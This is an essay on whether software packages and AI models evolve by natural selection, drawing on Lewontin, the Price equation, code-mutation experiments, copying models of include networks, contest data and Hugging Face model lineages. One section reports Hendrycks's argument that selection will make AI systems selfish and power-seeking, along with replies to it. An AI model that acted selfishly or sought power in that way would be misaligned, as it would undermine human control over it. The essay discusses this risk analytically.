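# Do software ecosystems evolve like living populations? Selection among programs and AI models, and what it means for controlling them

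## What it takes for a population to evolve

Software evolves in the biological sense if programs change over time as populations of organisms do. Copies differ from one another, the differences pass on to further copies, and some versions leave more copies than others. Engineers also use the word more loosely, for any program that changes as people maintain it. Nobody disputes that software evolves in this looser sense, but the biological claim needs to be tested.

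Suppose a developer publishes a package, a unit of software that people can install and that other software may need in order to run. This one converts dates from one format to another. Other programs come to need it, which makes it a dependency of theirs. Then two strangers each copy its source code and develop their copies separately. Programmers call such a copy a fork. One fork handles time zones properly, and thousands of projects adopt it. The other goes unused until its owner loses interest. Is this evolution, or just two people editing a file, one with better results?

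The same question applies to AI models. A present-day model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, copy and alter the weights of an open-weight model. People usually alter them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. This produces a new variant, a version that differs from others of its kind. A chain of variants, each copied or derived from the one before, is a lineage.

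Packages and models also have an environment, often called a software ecosystem. Mens, Claes and colleagues (2014), in *Studying Evolving Software Ecosystems based on Ecological Models*, found no common definition of the term. Some researchers mean a market of vendors and customers, and others mean a collection of projects developed together in one environment. Mens and colleagues preferred the second meaning but included the communities of developers and users along with the programs, all linked by shared code and a shared platform. In their examples, several hundred competing Linux distributions form one ecosystem around a common core, and each distribution is also an ecosystem of packages. They conceded that software researchers had so far borrowed little from ecology except its vocabulary.

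### Lewontin's three conditions

Most attempts to carry evolution outside biology start from a short list of conditions by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ (variation).
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

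While all three conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so the population does not need genes. He also did not require a struggle over scarce resources. For example, two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

His most useful example for software is an experiment on molecules rather than living things. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a strand of RNA in a tube with a copying enzyme and the chemical building blocks of RNA. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and it copied some of the resulting mutants faster than the original. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying, the original strand doubled in number every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

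By this standard the date package evolves. The forks differ, copies of each fork keep the difference, and one fork leaves far more copies. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith does not think a population is disqualified because its variation is deliberate, like the time-zone code a programmer added, rather than accidental, like mutations. His *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) compares several versions of the list of conditions and does not require randomness. Selection can work on variation that tends in a useful direction, though it may then explain less of the result.

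The same paper shows that Lewontin's 1970 wording of the list is too strict, because it requires fitness itself to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, average height rises in the next generation, even if height no longer affects reproductive success by then. Lewontin's later versions require only that the trait be heritable.

Timing affects comparisons of reproductive success too. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both split into exactly two offspring, type A after one day and type B after two. Their success is equal if we count offspring per individual, but after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. Anyone who counts forks or downloads has to do so over a fixed period, or a slow lineage and a fast one will look equally fit.

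Culling can change a population even when nothing reproduces. For example, if a registry deletes insecure packages and leaves the rest alone, the remaining packages are more secure on average. Godfrey-Smith treats such culling as one part of evolution by natural selection, insufficient by itself.

### Luck and breeding

A fork may spread because it handles time zones, or because a well-known developer happened to link to it. Biologists call the first process selection and the second drift. Selection is change that occurs because variants with some heritable trait leave more copies than others. Drift is change in how common variants are due to chance rather than their traits.

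Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* distinguishes realized fitness, the number of offspring an individual actually leaves, from expected fitness, the number it tends to leave. An organism with a one-half chance of no offspring and a one-half chance of ten has an expected fitness of five, although it will never have exactly five offspring. Download counts measure only realized fitness. Godfrey-Smith is a little suspicious of the line between selection and drift, since "accidents" have physical causes like everything else, and some patterns of success are just more regular than others. That seems fair, but anyone who wants to know whether a better-written fork would win again still needs to distinguish selection from drift.

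In artificial selection, people choose which variants reproduce, as a dog breeder does. Lewontin's conditions apply to it too. Godfrey-Smith (2007) remarks that biological theory does not need to separate natural from artificial selection, because the arithmetic is the same whether a wolf or a farmer removes the slow sheep. When users and companies choose which software succeeds, they are selecting, so their role is not evidence that software doesn't evolve.

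### The Price equation

Lewontin's list gives a yes or a no. To find out how much of a change selection accounts for, biologists can use an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in this form:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is the value of a measurable trait in each ancestor, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the trait's average from ancestors to descendants. The fitness $w$ is the number of descendants an ancestor leaves, and $\bar{w}$ is its average. The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ measures how much fitness and the trait rise and fall together. It equals the average of $w$ times $z$, minus the average of $w$ times the average of $z$. In the second term, $\Delta z$ is the average trait value of an ancestor's descendants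 minus the ancestor's own value. $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over all ancestors, and the $w$ inside the brackets gives more weight to ancestors with more descendants.

For example, one program might read 2 file formats and leave 1 copy, while another reads 4 and leaves 3 copies. If the trait $z$ is the number of formats a program reads and its fitness $w$ is the number of copies it leaves, the average trait is 3 and the average fitness is 2. The average of $w$ times $z$ is (1 × 2 + 3 × 4) / 2 = 7, so the covariance is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, and dividing by the average fitness gives 0.5. Counting directly gives the same increase from selection, since the four copies read 2, 4, 4 and 4 formats, and their average of 3.5 is 0.5 above the original 3.

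Now let the maintainers add one format to every copy. $\Delta z$ is 1 for both programs, the second term is (1 × 1 + 3 × 1) / 2 / 2 = 1, and the new average is 4.5. This is directed change, alteration made on purpose while a variant is being copied, and in this example it does twice as much as selection. The result depends on which copies the maintainers touch:

| What maintainers do to the four copies | Selection term | Second term | Change in the average |
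|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Add one format to every copy | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Add one format to the popular program's three copies | +0.5 | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| Add one format to the unpopular program's single copy | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Remove one format from two of the popular program's copies | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Lewontin called his conditions sufficient for evolution, but the last row shows that strictly they aren't, because a bias in inheritance can exactly cancel the effect of selection. The population in that row has variation, copies that resemble their parents, and differences in reproduction, yet its average does not change. Godfrey-Smith's chapter gives a biological version, in which taller individuals have slightly more offspring but those offspring are slightly shorter than their parents.

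The equation is an identity, so it holds for any two populations whose members can be linked as ancestors and descendants. Critics, including the biologist Martin Nowak, dismiss it as a tautology for that reason. Frank accepts the word but replies that a restatement can still be useful if it separates two things that were mixed together. The equation will not forecast the next round of copying, though, because fitnesses and edits may be different by then.

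It also doesn't separate selection from drift. The covariance is calculated from the copies that programs actually left, so the first term includes the effects of luck. Calling the 0.5 "selection" assumes that people copied the second program because it reads more formats, and we can't check that assumption with only two programs.

### Where software may differ most

In organisms the second term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA faithfully and regardless of its content, and mutations are not biased toward what would be useful (Nettle 2020, *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*). A steady trend toward better design in a living population is therefore good evidence of selection. The same is not true of human culture, because people forget, simplify and improve what they learn, often in the same direction as one another.

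Nettle's simulation of song shows that a trait can change in nearly the same way with selection, without it, or against it. A thousand singers in each generation learn from five singers in the generation before, over 20 generations, and the trait is how unpredictable a song is. In the first version, learners prefer teachers with simpler songs and reproduce them without bias, so selection makes songs simpler. In the second, they choose teachers at random but simplify a little as they learn, so there is no selection. In the third, they prefer teachers with the most complicated songs, so selection favors complexity, but they fail to reproduce all the complications. Average complexity falls along nearly identical curves in all three versions.

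Software, which Nettle did not study, combines features of his two cases. A machine copies a file more faithfully than any singer copies a song, so if everyone left the copies alone, the second term would be about zero, as with genes. But people fork a package mainly to change it, and they usually know which direction they want to take it. The second term is therefore where software is most likely to differ from organisms. Its size has to be measured, and a graph of packages improving year after year cannot establish it, for the same reason that Nettle's three curves cannot.

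It also affects what counts as "evolution". *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) describes three nested classes of evolutionary population. The widest contains populations in which the mix of types at one time largely explains the mix at the next. A narrower class contains those that change by selection, and the narrowest contains those that also inherit by replication. Nettle's second group of singers belongs only to the widest class, as would a package whose every user faithfully applied the maintainer's latest edit.

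Finally, both terms require countable parents. Nettle repeats Godfrey-Smith's remark that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all. A clean fork has an obvious parent, but when a program is assembled from pieces of fifty others, it is hard to say whose fitness went up.

### More and less Darwinian populations

Godfrey-Smith concluded in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that populations passing Lewontin's test vary so much that passing it is not very informative. He calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population, and treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Paradigm cases can build up new and useful structures over many generations. Others meet the conditions minimally, or only at the margin.

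O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of the book, sets out the five dimensions he names:

- **Fidelity of inheritance.** If copying is too sloppy, each generation loses what the last one gained.
- **Abundance of variation.** Selection needs differences. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, count most computer viruses as marginal cases because they multiply without mutating.
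- **Competition.** This is the degree to which members of the population compete with one another in reproducing.
- **Smoothness of the fitness landscape.** On a smooth landscape, a small change in a trait makes a small difference to fitness. Software often looks rugged by comparison, since one wrong character can stop a program from running.
- **Dependence of success on intrinsic traits.** An animal's long legs are intrinsic to it, and the lightning bolt that kills it is not. A package that comes with every copy of a popular operating system will leave many copies however good or bad its code is.

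The graded view differs from the minimal one on competition. Under the minimal view, Lewontin's bacteria evolve in unlimited broth without taking anything from each other. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) instead follows Godfrey-Smith in making reproductive competition a core attribute of the paradigm cases. Copying a program takes almost no resources, so one package can gain copies without another losing any. But two packages for handling dates do compete when a project needs only one of them.

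O'Connor doubts that anyone can give a population a definite position on these scales. She imagines one fitness landscape that is moderately smooth throughout and another that is half flat and half jagged. Both could have the same average smoothness, but selection would work very differently on them. Godfrey-Smith anticipated some of this and suggested using only "high", "intermediate" and "low", but O'Connor points out that coarser labels do not help, since neither landscape is clearly smoother. Her objection seems right, and it rules out any single score for how Darwinian a package registry or a family of models is, but it still leaves a list of things to examine one at a time.

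### What the conditions leave open

Lewontin's conditions can hold whatever the source of new variants and whoever decides which of them reproduce. Boudry and Friederich make this point against the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that AI systems will meet the three conditions and that natural selection will therefore tend to make them selfish and power-seeking. They offer dog breeding as a counterexample. Dogs vary, pass on their temperament, and leave different numbers of puppies, so dog breeding meets all three conditions. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing. Selfishness is common in the wild, where selection is blind, meaning that nobody sets the criteria. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks established only that AI systems will undergo selection in the minimal sense, while his conclusions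 require blind selection.

The argument does not show that breeding is safe, and its proponents don't claim that it does. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs. An army that kept copying whichever AI system was most lethal would fully control how the systems reproduced and would still end up with a lethal one.

Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is who controls reproduction. This is a matter of degree, since most house cats choose their own mates. A breeder decides which variants leave copies, which affects the first term of the Price equation. A developer who edits the copies affects the second, and someone could control either term without controlling the other. Boudry and Friederich think that guiding selection matters more than guiding variation, even when the variation is random. Nettle's third group of singers is a reason to be cautious about that ranking, because the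 changes made in learning had a larger effect than the choice of teachers, and in the opposite direction.

Lewontin's three conditions are therefore not enough to support the computer scientist Edward Lee's claim that technology evolves beyond our control. The same is true of claims about evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that can be copied with heritable differences and so undergo selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, and the commentary they were answering both treat uncontrolled evolution of such systems as a grave threat, but they disagree about how near it is.

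## Where new software variants come from

Much software arises through a process between blind mutation and deliberate editing, because programmers copy code without much thought and AI models now write a good part of what programmers ask for. The better the new variants are to begin with, the less selection contributes to the quality of the software that survives.

### Random edits to working programs

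In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random changes to 22 programs to test whether software is as fragile as it looks. Fourteen of the programs were in ordinary use, including the search tool grep and the database redis. Four came from a collection that researchers use to study software testing, and four were short sorting routines.

The team used three kinds of edit. A copy edit duplicates a piece of the program and inserts it somewhere else, a delete edit removes a piece, and a swap edit exchanges two pieces. None of these edits introduces code that wasn't already in the program. The pieces were statements in the source code or, in a separate series, instructions in assembly code, the low-level form that a compiler produces from the source. For each program and each kind of edit, the team made at least 200 variants, each with a single edit, and then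 ran the program's own tests on them.

Across all programs, 36.8% of the variants passed every test. The figure was 33.9% for source code edits and 39.6% for assembly code edits, and no program scored below 21.2%. Schulte and colleagues call the passing variants "neutral" and the share of a program's variants that are neutral its "mutational robustness."

To avoid inflating the result, the experiment was limited to edits in code that the tests run, since damage elsewhere would go unnoticed, and variants that compile to identical code were counted only once. But moving whole statements around is less disruptive than hitting random keys, so the experiment doesn't show that programs tolerate typing errors.

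"Neutral" also means only that a variant passed the tests, and tests are incomplete. When the team checked only that variants of a sorting routine compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% passed. With tests that exercised every line, the average across four sorting routines was 26.7%. The average was 29.8% for the research collection and 43.7% for the programs in ordinary use, whose tests reached well under half of their code. Schulte and colleagues regard these differences as small, but they are in the direction we would expect if weaker tests let broken variants through. Some of the "neutral" variants of ordinary programs are therefore probably broken in ways the tests didn't detect.

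The figure of about a quarter for the sorting routines is harder to dismiss. The team read through 35 neutral variants of bubble sort and found that all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal variables without affecting the answer, and six did some redundant work. At least 29 were not equivalent to the original but still met the specification. There are many correct ways to sort a list, and a random edit often produces another one.

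Neutral variants can become useful when circumstances change, like Spiegelman's RNA mutant, which had no advantage until a chemical slowed copying. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program, judging neutrality with tests that did not detect the bugs. Extra tests that did detect them showed that the variants had fixed 12 of the 55 bugs, across eight of the programs. Neutral edits can also accumulate. The team put a sorting routine of fewer than 200 instructions through 250 successive random edits, discarding any variant that failed a test, and still had working programs at the end. Some engineers also mutate programs deliberately, so that an attack on one copy fails on another.

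None of this is enough to turn a sorting routine into a web browser. In *Using biology and ecology as inspiration for software maintenance*, Grosjean (2014), a marine biologist who also writes software, asked whether a cluster of computers could evolve software by installing a program over and over, changing a few lines at random each time, and keeping whatever produced something interesting. He answered that there would never be enough computers. Bacteria did most of life's evolving, at least 10³⁰ of them are alive today, and he thought blind mutation of software would need a similar number of machines.

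That number is an analogy, not a calculation. Nobody knows how many trials a browser would take, and programmers, unlike life, can start from working code. Still, the repair experiment supports Grosjean's general point. Most of the successful repairs were small changes, such as deleting a bad statement, correcting a constant or replacing one comparison with another. One bug that every attempt failed to fix needed a call to a different function with exactly the right inputs. Searching up to 20,000 variants per program instead of 5,000 did not improve the results.

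Grosjean made exceptions for mutation confined to the faulty part of a program and for mutation that draws on patterns already known to work. The edits by Schulte and colleagues partly fit the second exception, because every piece they inserted came from a working program.

### Tinkering and the shape of software

Programmers also reuse code that already works. In *The Evolutionary Ecology of Software*, Valverde, Vidiella and Duran-Nebreda (2025) call this tinkering, meaning that programmers try new combinations of existing code without a full plan. They argue that tinkering accounts for much of the large-scale structure of software, including structure that looks designed.

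Their evidence comes from networks of files. A file written in the language C can contain "include" lines, each naming another file whose code it needs. If we draw every file as a point and every include line as a link, a few files have a huge number of incoming links while most have hardly any. Network researchers call such a distribution heavy-tailed, and they call the well-connected files hubs. The share of files with $k$ incoming links falls roughly as $k^{-2}$, so files with 20 incoming links are about a quarter as common as files with 10.

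It is tempting to conclude that hubs are hubs because their code is especially good. A model by two physicists, Krapivsky and Redner, in *Log-Networks*, produces hubs without any such difference. They had in mind authors who copy references out of the papers they cite instead of looking up the originals. Applied to software, it works like this:

1. Add files to the network one at a time.
2. Let each new file pick $m$ existing files at random, whatever those files do.
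3. Link the new file to each of its picks with probability $p$.
4. Copy each link that a picked file already has with probability $q$.

This is roughly what happens when a programmer starts a new file from an old one and keeps some of its include lines.

Suppose there are $N$ files and $L$ links. A file picked at random has $L/N$ outgoing links on average, so each pick gives the new file an average of $p + qL/N$ links. There are $m$ picks, and therefore

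$$\frac{dL}{dN} = mp + mq\,\frac{L}{N}$$

We want to know what happens to the average number of links per file, $K = L/N$. Substituting $L = KN$ turns the left side into $K + N\,dK/dN$, and rearranging gives

$$N\,\frac{dK}{dN} = mp + (mq - 1)K$$

The product $mq$ compares the links that a new file inherits with the links that an average file already has. There are three cases:

- **$mq < 1$.** New files inherit fewer links than the average file has. $K$ stops changing when the right side reaches zero, at $K = mp/(1-mq)$.
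- **$mq = 1$.** New files inherit as many links as the average file has and add $mp$ of their own. The term in $K$ disappears, and the solution is $K = mp \ln N$ plus a constant.
- **$mq > 1$.** New files inherit more links than the average file has, which raises the average for the next file to copy. $K$ grows as a power of the number of files, $N^{mq-1}$.

The difference becomes large as a project grows. If $mp = 1$ and the network starts from a single file, the equation gives these averages:

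| $mq$ | Links per file at 100 files | Links per file at 10,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 198 |

(The web version of the chapter by Valverde and colleagues prints the threshold as $mp = 1$, but the algebra requires $mq = 1$.)

The hubs come from the copying step. Each file is equally likely to be picked, but a file that 50 others include can also gain a link whenever the new file picks one of those 50. Popular files therefore gain links faster, even though the model doesn't assume that programmers know which files are popular. In the simplest version, where each new file picks one file and copies all its links, Krapivsky and Redner show that the share of files with $i$ incoming links is $1/((i+1)(i+2))$. Half the files have none, a sixth have one, and for large $i$ the share falls as $i^{-2}$. Outgoing links have no such tail, because a file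 gains none after it joins the network.

In *Logarithmic Growth Dynamics in Software Networks*, Valverde and Solé compared the model with 557 snapshots of the include networks of seven open-source projects. The exponent for incoming links averaged 2.08, and the model predicts 2 when $mq = 1$. The number of links also grew about as the model predicts for that value, with the average per file rising logarithmically. Valverde and colleagues add that a copying model predicts how often particular small patterns of links appear. Some researchers had interpreted such patterns as building blocks that exist because of their function.

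The files in the model don't do anything, so none of these patterns can come from some files doing their job better than others. If real software shows the same patterns, the patterns alone are not evidence of adaptation. As with Nettle's singers, but now at the level of the population, a regular result is consistent with more than one cause.

Function may still matter. The model predicts how many hubs there will be but not which files become hubs, and those may well be the project's most useful files. The fit is also a weaker test of the model than it sounds, because Valverde and Solé assumed $mq = 1$ when they fitted the growth curves and smoothed out fluctuations by fitting a running total. They concede that their snapshots are too coarse to test the copying rule directly.

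The model also takes $mq$ as given, without explaining why its value for software is so close to 1. Valverde and Solé suggest that the value reflects a compromise, since a program needs enough links to do complicated things but few enough that people can still change it. That is itself an explanation by adaptation. Their data also show the effects of deliberate planning. From August 1998 until July 1999, when developers were adding 3D graphics to the windowing system XFree86, the number of links grew much faster than the model predicts. Many links then disappeared at once, but the number recovered quickly and eventually returned to the predicted curve.

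### Programmers who copy the leader

For a closer look at how people produce variants, we need a record of who copied what. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, had one. The software company MathWorks ran 19 week-long contests between 1998 and 2012, with about 120 participants in each and 47,967 entries in total. Each contest set a problem too hard to solve exactly in the time available, so an entry could nearly always be improved. Once an entry had its score, everyone could see its code and build on it. (In the later contests, this openness began on the third day.)

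Participants copied heavily, mostly from the current leader. At least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries, and half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the leader, on a scale where 1 means the same lines of code. The copying worked, in that the best solution ended up scoring 40 times better than the first, on average. Yet only about 6% of entries beat the leader at the time, even though participants made changes deliberately and could see the best existing solution and its score. Selection therefore still had to filter out many unsuccessful variants.

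Miu and colleagues sorted the changes into tweaks, which stay close to the current leader, and leaps, which depart from it. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries. Among entries that took the lead, the ratio was 16 to one, so a tweak was roughly five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But a successful leap improved the score by about 11 times as much, on average, as a successful tweak. By these figures, leaps accounted for around two fifths of the total improvement, although they made up only one in 17 of the new leaders. Results varied enormously around these averages, and many leaps failed badly.

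The contests also show how hard it is to identify a program's parents. Nine in ten entries drew on five or fewer recent entries. But when Miu and colleagues traced each line back to the entry that introduced it, the average entry had 49 original sources, because anyone who copies the leader also copies the code the leader took from others.

Variety fell as the contests went on because everyone was refining the same few solutions. A fixed problem with a visible score probably encourages this more than ordinary programming does. Miu and colleagues point out that nobody could win by inventing a new use for the code, which is one way technology diversifies outside contests. Their later study of the same contests, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), found that progress came mainly from participants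 who switched between copying and innovating, and that those who nearly always did one or the other contributed less.

### Variants written by AI

Valverde and colleagues worry that AI models will reduce the variety of software in a similar way, by giving everyone the same common solutions. They compare this with games for the Atari 2600 console, whose code became more repetitive as companies copied one another before the industry crashed in 1983. Games for the VIC-20 home computer stayed complex, and the VIC-20 declined because a better machine replaced it. Two machines are too few to support a general conclusion, but there is now direct evidence about AI.

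By default, models produce less variety than people. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming problems and compared the correct ones with human-written solutions. The Vendi score, which is roughly the number of truly different solutions in a set, averaged 14.27 for the human sets and 4.84 for the most varied model.

That comparison is between one model and many people, but pooling all 24 models raised the score only to 6.69. The models tended to use whichever approach was already more popular among people. Asking for variety helped more than adding models. When Jangra and Muresan told one model to make each solution different from its earlier ones, it scored about 70% as high as people did with the same number of solutions. The comparison favors people because the benchmark consists largely of problems that people had solved in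 clearly different ways, and because 22 of the 24 models were open-weight, many of them small or several years old.

Another comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), found that AI-written code resembles other AI-written code more than it resembles human code, whichever model wrote it. The AI-written functions were about half as long as human ones and more formulaic.

People choose, combine and edit what models suggest, so finished software may differ from the models' output. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived open-source projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. By 2026, all 50 showed signs of AI agent use, but functions within projects had not become consistently more alike. Similarity did not change significantly in Python, and Java functions added after 2021 were less alike than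 earlier ones.

I would not make much of the fall in Java.

The study compared each function with its 20 closest matches in the same project. Close matches were easier to find in the 2021 versions, which had about ten times as many functions to match against. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is fairer because the numbers of new functions were similar, and it shows no significant change in either language.

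There is some evidence that AI widens the variety of software. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions and estimated that AI wrote about 30% of those from American contributors to the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of 2024. They also compared each programmer's work across periods of heavier and lighter AI use. At that 30% level, programmers took up 2.2% more new libraries (packages of ready-made code) and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. Some of the combinations were new to everyone, not just the programmer. The effects are small, and AI may not be the cause, since people may turn to it when they start on something unfamiliar.

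These results conflict less than they seem to, because code can become more uniform in some respects and stay varied in others. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 entries to 285 machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle, from 2019 to mid-2026. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, entries to the same contest grew more alike in their wording, such as variable names and data-loading commands. Burtch found no comparable trend in their overall approach to the problem. The wording also grew more alike among contestants who had been active before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners does not explain the convergence.

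The clearest example is the random seed, a number that programmers set so that others can repeat a run exactly. Most consider the choice unimportant, and many picked 42 as a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the entries that set a seed used 42. By May 2026, 91.9% did. A seed of 42 hardly ever makes a program better, so selection among programs probably didn't cause the increase. The more likely cause is that AI tools kept writing 42 into new code. That would be a bias in how variants arise, like the tendency of Nettle's singers to simplify.

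Burtch's explanation is that people still choose the method but leave details such as the seed to the model, and those details converge. The convergence may be weaker on Kaggle than elsewhere, because its contestants have a reason to differ from one another. A developer who only wants a bug fixed may let the model choose the method too, and Burtch expects approaches to become more alike where people delegate that much.

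## How traits pass from one program or AI model to the next

A better way of handling time zones can spread only if copies keep it, which is easy in software because a computer copies a file bit for bit. Anyone can confirm the result by comparing checksums, short numbers calculated from a file's contents. A thousandth-generation copy is as good as the first, a level of accuracy that organisms never reach.

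Programmers usually record the edits they make after copying a program. A version control system such as Git stores a project as a chain of snapshots, each with a pointer to the one before it. A fork starts with the whole chain, so two forks of a project have the same snapshots up to the day they split. When a developer merges two lines of work, the new snapshot points to the latest snapshot in each.

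Borrowed code leaves gaps in this record. When a programmer pastes forty lines from another project, the copy is exact, but the receiving project's history credits the lines to that programmer and doesn't record where they came from. Copying code this way is horizontal transfer, the passing of traits between unrelated lineages. Miu and colleagues could find the 49 sources of an average contest entry only because every entry was in one database.

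AI models inherit weights. Fine-tuning starts from an exact copy of the parent's weights and changes them slightly. Quantization stores each weight less precisely to save space, but it preserves most of the original. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared a quantized copy of the language model Mistral-7B with the original in *modelDNA*, a report on a tool for tracing models' ancestry. The copy took up less than a third of the space. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction, the pair scored 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

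### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest public collection of AI models is on the website Hugging Face, where developers who upload a model can name the model they made it from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these entries to build family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. In one tree, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants over five generations. Its 18 children are 13 quantized copies and five fine-tuned models. Only two children, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own.

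To measure how alike related models are, Laufer and colleagues kept only the fine-tuning links, so that no model had more than one parent. They treated each model's metadata as its DNA. This metadata is a short structured text that lists details such as the model's licence, task and supported languages. They counted the terms in each text, gave more weight to terms that few models use, and calculated the cosine similarity between texts, which is 1 when two texts have the same mix of terms and 0 when they share none.

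Related models were much more alike than random pairs, and similarity generally fell with distance in the tree. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Five other versions of the measure, some using the models' documentation instead of the metadata, showed the same general trends.

Laufer and colleagues also followed single traits from parent to child, and found that the licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 inheritances. For each pair of common licences, they checked which more often replaced the other. They then found a single ordering of the licences that fitted 132 of these 140 trends, or 94%. They call the trends "drifts", though in biology drift has no steady direction. Because they chose the ordering to fit the data, it would have fitted more than 50% of the trends even if the changes were random, but far fewer than 94%.

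The ordering runs roughly from companies' own licences to standard open-source ones, with Google's Gemma licence first. The Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a derived model to pass on the same terms, yet developers who replaced it mostly chose the MIT or Apache 2.0 licences, which have no such requirement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement.

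Other traits also changed in consistent directions. Derived models had fewer languages listed than their parents, and increasingly only English. Their model cards, which describe a model and its uses, were about half as long. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

### Why siblings might be more alike than parent and child

Random mutation would produce the opposite result. Write a parent's traits as a list of numbers $p$, and the traits of its child number $i$ as

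$$c_i = p + \mu + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average change among the parent's children, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is peculiar to one child. If the peculiarities are independent and average out to zero, and $\sigma^2$ is their average squared size, then the average squared distances are

$$\text{parent to child: } |\mu|^2 + \sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{sibling to sibling: } 2\sigma^2$$

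Blind mutation has no preferred direction, so $\mu$ is zero and siblings are further from each other than from their parent. Siblings are closer to each other only if the change they share outweighs their differences, which happens when $|\mu|^2$ is larger than $\sigma^2$. For example, if a parent lists ten languages and each of its children lists only English, every child differs from the parent by nine languages and from its siblings by none.

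The shared change $\mu$ is the Price equation's $\Delta z$ for a single parent. The equation's second term averages $\Delta z$ over all parents, so it could be close to zero if different families changed in different directions. That is unlikely, at least for licences, because the licence ordering describes one direction of change across all the families. Together, the shared change and the licence ordering are good evidence that the second term is large.

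These findings are weaker evidence that anyone intended the change. Many developers use the same fine-tuning software, which fills in some of the metadata and may also write the model card. This makes siblings look alike, just as Kaggle entries came to share the seed 42. The metadata also includes a tag naming the parent, which siblings share and the parent lacks. If the comparison included that tag, it made siblings look more alike. Large families also dominate the sample, since a parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs of siblings and a parent with two contributes one. Finally, developers probably discard fine-tuned models that disappoint them. If so, some of the apparent directed change is selection that happened before upload.

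Metadata only describes a model. Two models with identical metadata can behave differently, and changing a model's licence doesn't change its behaviour.

The weights show the reverse pattern. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, fine-tuned the same image model three times, changing only the random seed. The three siblings were further from each other than from their parent. Blind mutation would produce this pattern, but so can training all three towards the same result, because many different sets of weights can do the same job, just as many different programs can sort a list. A better test would put the same questions to parents and children and check whether the children's answers had moved the same way.

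### Reading ancestry from the weights

Most models have no usable record of their parents. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues analyzed over 800,000 Hugging Face models and found that about 60% had no model card or one with no useful information about ancestry. The other cards often listed only the original base model. After checking 500 cards by hand, they estimated that only about a fifth of all models had a card that listed their actual parent.

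They therefore worked out a way to recover family trees from weights alone:

1. Measure the distance between the weights of every pair of models. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance matched the number of links between two models almost perfectly.
2. Calculate each model's kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values its weights include. Kurtosis tends to rise while a model learns general abilities and fall during fine-tuning, so of two neighboring models the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent.
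3. Find the tree that connects all the models with the shortest total distance, with a penalty for links that run against the kurtosis.

Horwitz and colleagues' method found 94% of the parent-child links among 105 fully fine-tuned image models from five families, including which model was the parent. In a deeper tree of 121 models, it found 79%. Among five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it got every link right except one, where it mistook a sibling for a child. Using the method requires knowing in advance which kind of training each model had, and Horwitz and colleagues had not tested it on a collection as large as Hugging Face.

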